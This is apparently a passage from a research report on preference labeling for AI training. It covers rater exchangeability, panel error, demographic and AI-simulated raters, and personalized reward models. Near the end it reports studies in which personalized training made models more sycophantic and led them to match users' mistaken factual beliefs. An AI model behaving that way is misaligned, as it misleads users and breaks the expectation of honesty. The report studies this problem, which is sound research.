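A developer could get the terms of the earlier score-gap formula, w(2p − 1) + s, from different sources. A representative pool of raters would supply w, the importance of correctness, and s, the preference for one answer's style. People or sources with a good record on the subject would supply p, the probability that answer A is correct. If the public's average values are w = 1 and s = 0.5, and the best estimate of p is 0.25, the gap is 0. Using the public's estimate of p, 0.75, would give a gap of 1 in favor of A.

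This would work only if raters could judge style without being influenced by their factual beliefs. The developer could help by having them compare answers that make the same factual claims and differ only in tone. For the mortgage question, the developer could tell raters which inflation rate to assume and ask how much they would pay for a predictable monthly payment.

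## When can one rater stand in for another?

One rater can stand in for another if swapping them leaves the joint distribution of the labels unchanged. Statisticians call such raters exchangeable.

Two raters are exchangeable if replacing one with the other doesn't change the distribution of labels. Two raters who each choose answer A at random 65% of the time are exchangeable, even though they will often disagree. People who share a mistaken belief can also be exchangeable with one another. In the earlier inflation example, the two groups chose the false 6% figure at different rates, so a rater from one group can't stand in for a rater from the other.

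### Why a larger panel may not help

Suppose raters from one group score the accuracy of answers on a seven-point scale. Their group offset, the part of the error they share, has a standard deviation of 0.5 across answers, and each rater's individual noise has a standard deviation of 1.5. The typical error of the average of k ratings is then

√(0.5² + 1.5²/k)

This is 1.58 points for one rater, 0.71 for nine and 0.52 for a hundred. It never falls below 0.5, however many raters the developer hires.

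The raters on this panel are exchangeable with one another, but not with people outside the group, who have a different offset. Nine raters from nine groups with unrelated offsets would have a typical error of 0.53, almost as low as that of a hundred raters from one group. Mixing groups helps less if the groups all err in the same direction, for example because everyone overestimates inflation.

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, derive a general version for exchangeable raters:

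mean squared error = bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k

Here bias is the average error, V is the variance of one rater's errors around that average, and γ is the correlation between two raters' errors. The seven-point example has no bias, a V of 2.5 and a γ of 0.1. Even with this weak correlation, adding raters barely helps after the first hundred, since 900 more would lower the typical error only from 0.52 to 0.50.

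### When a swap is reasonable

One rater can reasonably stand in for another when both apply the same clear criterion, can check the relevant facts and do not share errors. The same two people may therefore be interchangeable when they judge grammar but not when they judge financial advice. Judging which of two programs returns the correct output comes close to meeting all three conditions. Raters asked which answer is more "helpful" may not meet the first, because they violate measurement invariance if they interpret the word differently. The mortgage question fails the other two, because nobody can check next year's inflation and members of one party tend to err in the same direction.

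Raters' role may also matter. *From Preference Data to Personalization* compares how often raters in different datasets preferred the more validating answer when a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts, that answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23 percentage points. The margin was 3 points in a dataset whose crowdworkers imagined they had written the request, and −2 points in Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries to study diverse values. The prompts and answers also differed across datasets, so the raters' role may explain only part of the gap.

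### People from the same group

Ali and colleagues found substantial disagreement within every demographic group they measured, and attempts to predict individual ratings also suggest that people with the same traits can give different labels. Demographic records may therefore do little to help a developer replace one rater with another.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets in which 2,614 people had rated texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. They trained a language model to predict each person's rating from the text alone, from the text plus the person's age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus a unique ID number. When the model had already seen other ratings by the same people, adding the demographic traits improved its predictions somewhat, and adding the ID improved them much more. For people it had never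 seen, adding the traits barely helped.

Most of the benefit from the traits came from raters whose combination of traits was unique. The model could use that combination to identify each of these raters and learn their individual habits. It made no consistent gains on raters who shared a profile with many others, who are the ones a developer would want to substitute for one another.

*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion using richer profiles that include political ideology. Its best model for hate speech scored 0.73 on F1, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect. A model that learned each rater separately, without demographic information, scored 0.61. But the researchers split their data by text, and almost every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data. The model may again have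 used the profiles partly to recognize individual raters.

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) provides somewhat better evidence that demographics help. Its model did best on a toxicity dataset in which only 40% of raters appeared in both the training and test data. But the model also received each rater's identity, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of demographics.

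Traits may predict so little partly because people differ question by question. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) measured how far each answer was from the question's average in a survey that about 2,000 people took twice, roughly four weeks apart. About 61% of the variance in these deviations was stable over time. Of those 61 percentage points, 6 reflected a person's general tendency to answer high or low, and 55 were specific to that person's answers to a particular question. If preference labels behave similarly, two raters who are equally strict overall can still disagree consistently on particular answers.

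Differences between group averages can still be large enough to matter. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models for the HUMAINE evaluation project. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

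Age may not be the direct cause of these shifts. Participants chose their own topics, so older and younger people may have tested the models on different tasks. Many of the lower-ranked models were also statistically indistinguishable, so small differences in votes could move them several places. Because HUMAINE compares group averages, it can't show whether two 60-year-olds would choose the same answer.

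### Experts and informed raters

A developer may replace an ordinary rater with an expert. In the seven-point example, an expert with a typical error of 0.6 is as accurate as the average of about 20 ordinary raters. An expert with a typical error below 0.5 is more accurate than the average of any number of them, because averaging does not remove the 0.5-point offset they share.

An expert's advantage applies only to the factual part of a judgment. An economist may forecast inflation better than most raters do, but has no special knowledge of how much a predictable mortgage payment is worth to a family with little savings. Experts can also share errors. If several economists rely on the same forecasting model, they may all miss the same oil shock, and hiring more economists who use it would add little.

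Another option is to give ordinary raters evidence. Suppose a background document lowers their group offset to 0.2 and their individual noise to 1.2, but a misleading figure in it gives them all a common error of 0.6. The typical error of a single rater falls from 1.58 to 1.36, but that of a panel of a hundred rises from 0.52 to 0.64. At these values, the document improves panels of up to five raters and makes larger ones worse. Resnick and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they averaged judgments from people who had read shared links. Giving raters different reliable sources should preserve more of the benefit.

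Once raters are informed, their choices no longer represent what the uninformed public would choose. This makes their ratings less useful to a developer who wants to predict which answers users will like, but more useful to one who wants to know what users would choose if they had the facts.

### AI models told to play a rater

AI models are the cheapest substitute, and how well they work depends on what a developer asks them to do. Amin and colleagues had models estimate what percentage of a group, such as women, would find an online comment toxic. For comparison, at least 50 members of the group had given their own ratings of each of the 120 comments. One estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five direct ratings by women.

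A single yes or no gives little information about a percentage, while the model's estimate was somewhat biased but varied little. The model's squared error was between a fifth and a third of that from one human rating. Averaging k independent ratings divides their squared error by k, so the model's estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five human ratings. Further samples from the same model added little because they were so similar to one another, while further human ratings would keep reducing the error.

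The models did worse on narrowly defined or less common groups. Asking them to reason at length sometimes made their estimates worse, apparently because they began applying a definition of toxicity instead of estimating how people would react.

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, had 23 open models rate offensiveness, politeness and intimacy, with and without a profile telling the model to answer as a member of a group. Without a profile, the models matched White and college-educated raters best. Adding a profile moved the ratings of instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow users' requests, closer to those of White people and men but further from those of Black people, Asian people and women.

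The table compares how far a group's actual ratings differed from the average with how far the profile shifted instruction-tuned models' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rating task and group | Real difference | Shift in the models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black raters | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness, women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Politeness, Asian raters | −0.027 | +0.029 |

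The models exaggerated one difference, produced another that doesn't exist and reversed the third. Estimating a percentage may therefore be safer than role-play, though the two experiments used different models and measures, so they don't directly compare the two instructions. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites earlier research that similarly found models were better at describing the distribution of opinions in a group than at simulating it.

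Imitating a particular person is harder still. Ahn and colleagues found that a model given someone's demographic traits explained 2.2% of the variation in how people's answers differed from the average, and 4.4% when given extensive records from earlier surveys. Predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the model. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni, 2026) also found no clear overall benefit from personas, and the largest distortions affected a few questions and underrepresented groups.

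Models can also be confident in labels that people did not choose. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which a model's label matched none of the human ratings of a text. The larger of the four models they tested were more confident in these labels than the smaller ones. But all four were small and fairly old, and a label is not necessarily wrong when none of a handful of raters chose it.

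*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to preference labeling. It invited PRISM participants back after two years. In the new experiment, 530 people talked to four models and ranked them. GPT-4o then simulated each participant's rankings, using that person's demographics and written statements of values and preferences. The simulated rankings reproduced the models' overall popularity with a correlation of 0.98 or higher.

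For individuals, GPT-4o did much worse. It identified a participant's favorite model 40% of the time when it read that person's conversations and 32% of the time when it held its own. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, and participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favorite 69% of the time. The order in which GPT-4o saw the models also strongly influenced its rankings. In its own conversations, it ranked the first model it saw as the best 45% of the time and the last one 7% of the time.

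The simulated participants also avoided some of the topics where factual beliefs differ most. They raised general policy questions such as remote work, while real participants asked about immigration, abortion and recent events. A developer who relied on the simulations would collect few labels on the questions where belief bias is most likely.

Newer models have been no better at guessing people's stated probabilities. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho et al., 2026) tested how well 13 language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, could predict people's answers to US household surveys from their background, earlier answers and economic conditions. On numerical questions, the best model's error was 12% lower than that of repeating each person's previous answer. On questions about probabilities, including the chances people gave to different inflation rates, no model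 beat repeating the previous answer. If a developer needs a rater's inflation forecast, the rater's own earlier answer may be a better substitute than an AI model's guess.

Even a perfect imitation of a rater would copy that rater's mistakes, and it would go out of date whenever partisan forecasts reversed, as they did after the 2024 election.

### Should training preserve disagreement?

Advocates of pluralistic alignment want AI models to reflect the range of people's views instead of a single average. Occhipinti and colleagues explain that a model can match average preferences and still fail to reflect the judgments of particular groups. If 30% of raters find a joke offensive, a majority label omits their view, even though they have made no mistake.

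Coyne's distinction between facts and contested values suggests a reply. The statistics office will settle a disagreement about next year's inflation when it publishes the figure, so treating that disagreement as a permanent difference in perspective would preserve somebody's error. That figure would not resolve a disagreement about how much inflation to accept in exchange for more jobs.

Even before the inflation figure is published, disagreement among raters about a forecast can help the developer see that the answer is uncertain. The model could then learn to give a range. But the share of raters who expect high inflation is not a reliable estimate of its probability, because the raters may all have relied on the same news.

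A developer can separate the two kinds of disagreement by asking whether raters would still disagree if they all knew the relevant facts. By this test, even disagreement about the trade-off between inflation and jobs is partly factual. Suppose two raters would both accept an extra percentage point of inflation to save 300,000 jobs, but not to save 100,000. One supports a policy that would add that point because he thinks it would save 400,000 jobs, while the other opposes it because he thinks it would save 50,000. Their dispute is factual, since they have the same values, but data may never settle it because nobody can observe what would have happened without the policy.

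Disagreements about whether an answer is misleading can also involve both facts and values. Suppose an answer correctly says that prices have risen by 20% in four years, but leaves out that inflation over the past year was only 2.6%. Raters could agree on both figures and still disagree about whether the answer is misleading. Part of their disagreement is about what readers will conclude, which a developer could test by showing readers the answer and asking them to estimate current inflation. If many say 5%, the answer has misled them. Whether the writer should have made the answer longer to prevent this is a question of values.

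The labels in *From Preference Data to Personalization* help sort such cases. Graders can mark a claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. "Partially valid" covers a claim that is partly true but omits an important qualification, which fits the example about prices. But graders must still decide which omissions are important, so people with different values could assign different labels. Asking separately what readers concluded and whether the omission was acceptable would keep the two issues apart.

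### A separate reward for each user

A developer can also preserve disagreement by personalizing the reward model, so that the same answer can score high for one user and low for another.

Kirk and colleagues tested a version of this idea that trains the policy directly on comparisons. The model learns a short numerical code for each user and takes it as input before the user's prompt. It builds these codes from shared components, so what it learns from one user can improve its responses to others. New users get a general code. The researchers compared this model with one trained on everyone's pooled preferences, an untuned model, and a model given a written description of the user.

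| Model | Share choosing its first response | Rating compared with the untuned model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized training | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Untuned | 22.0% | – |
| Written description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Personalized training raised ratings only about 1.5 points above pooled training. For most purposes in this experiment, other people's preferences were a good substitute for the user's own. But the pooled model may already have learned preferences linked to the topics that returning participants liked to discuss. The models were also small, and nobody checked whether the preferred answers were more accurate.

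Both kinds of training made the model more sycophantic, by an average of 0.5 points on a ten-point scale. After the researchers accounted for length and other traits, each additional point of sycophancy was associated with a rating from participants that was 2.25 points higher.

This supports the main objection to personalization, that it may give each user the error they prefer. The table illustrates this with the inflation example, showing the share of false answers when the starting model is equally likely to give either answer and the optimization strength, β, is 5.

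| Users | Pooled reward | Personalized reward |
|---|---|---|
| The 70% who mostly believe the 6% figure | 96% | 99.9% |
| The 30% who mostly know the official figure | 96% | 1.4% |
| Everyone | 96% | 70% |

Personalization reduces the total number of false answers here because the mistaken majority no longer determines the answers everyone else gets. But the people who hold the mistaken belief are almost never corrected.

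Results differ on how often this happens. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) also found that personalized models sometimes answered factual questions to fit a user's history instead of the truth. But in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), personalization did not significantly change how often eight of nine models agreed with users' wrong answers to difficult exam questions. Those questions covered subjects such as law and philosophy, where a profile may reveal little about which wrong answer a user believes.

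A model can adapt its explanation to the user without changing the facts, and personalization can even help correct people's beliefs. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), participants who received personalized AI responses moved 0.35 points toward the truth on the study's scale, compared with 0.10 in the control group.

In the score-gap formula, a developer could give each user their own weight on correctness (w) and taste (s) but use the same probability of correctness (p) for everyone. A user who badly wants a predictable mortgage payment could still get advice to fix the rate, but the inflation forecast in that advice would be the same one every other user sees.

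The codes in PRISM-X cannot guarantee this, because the model learns them from choices, which mix users' beliefs with their values. Asking users directly what they value would separate the two better, and people seem to prefer it. On average, participants in PRISM-X rated the acceptability of personalization methods based on their explicit judgments and stated preferences at 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics or chat history.
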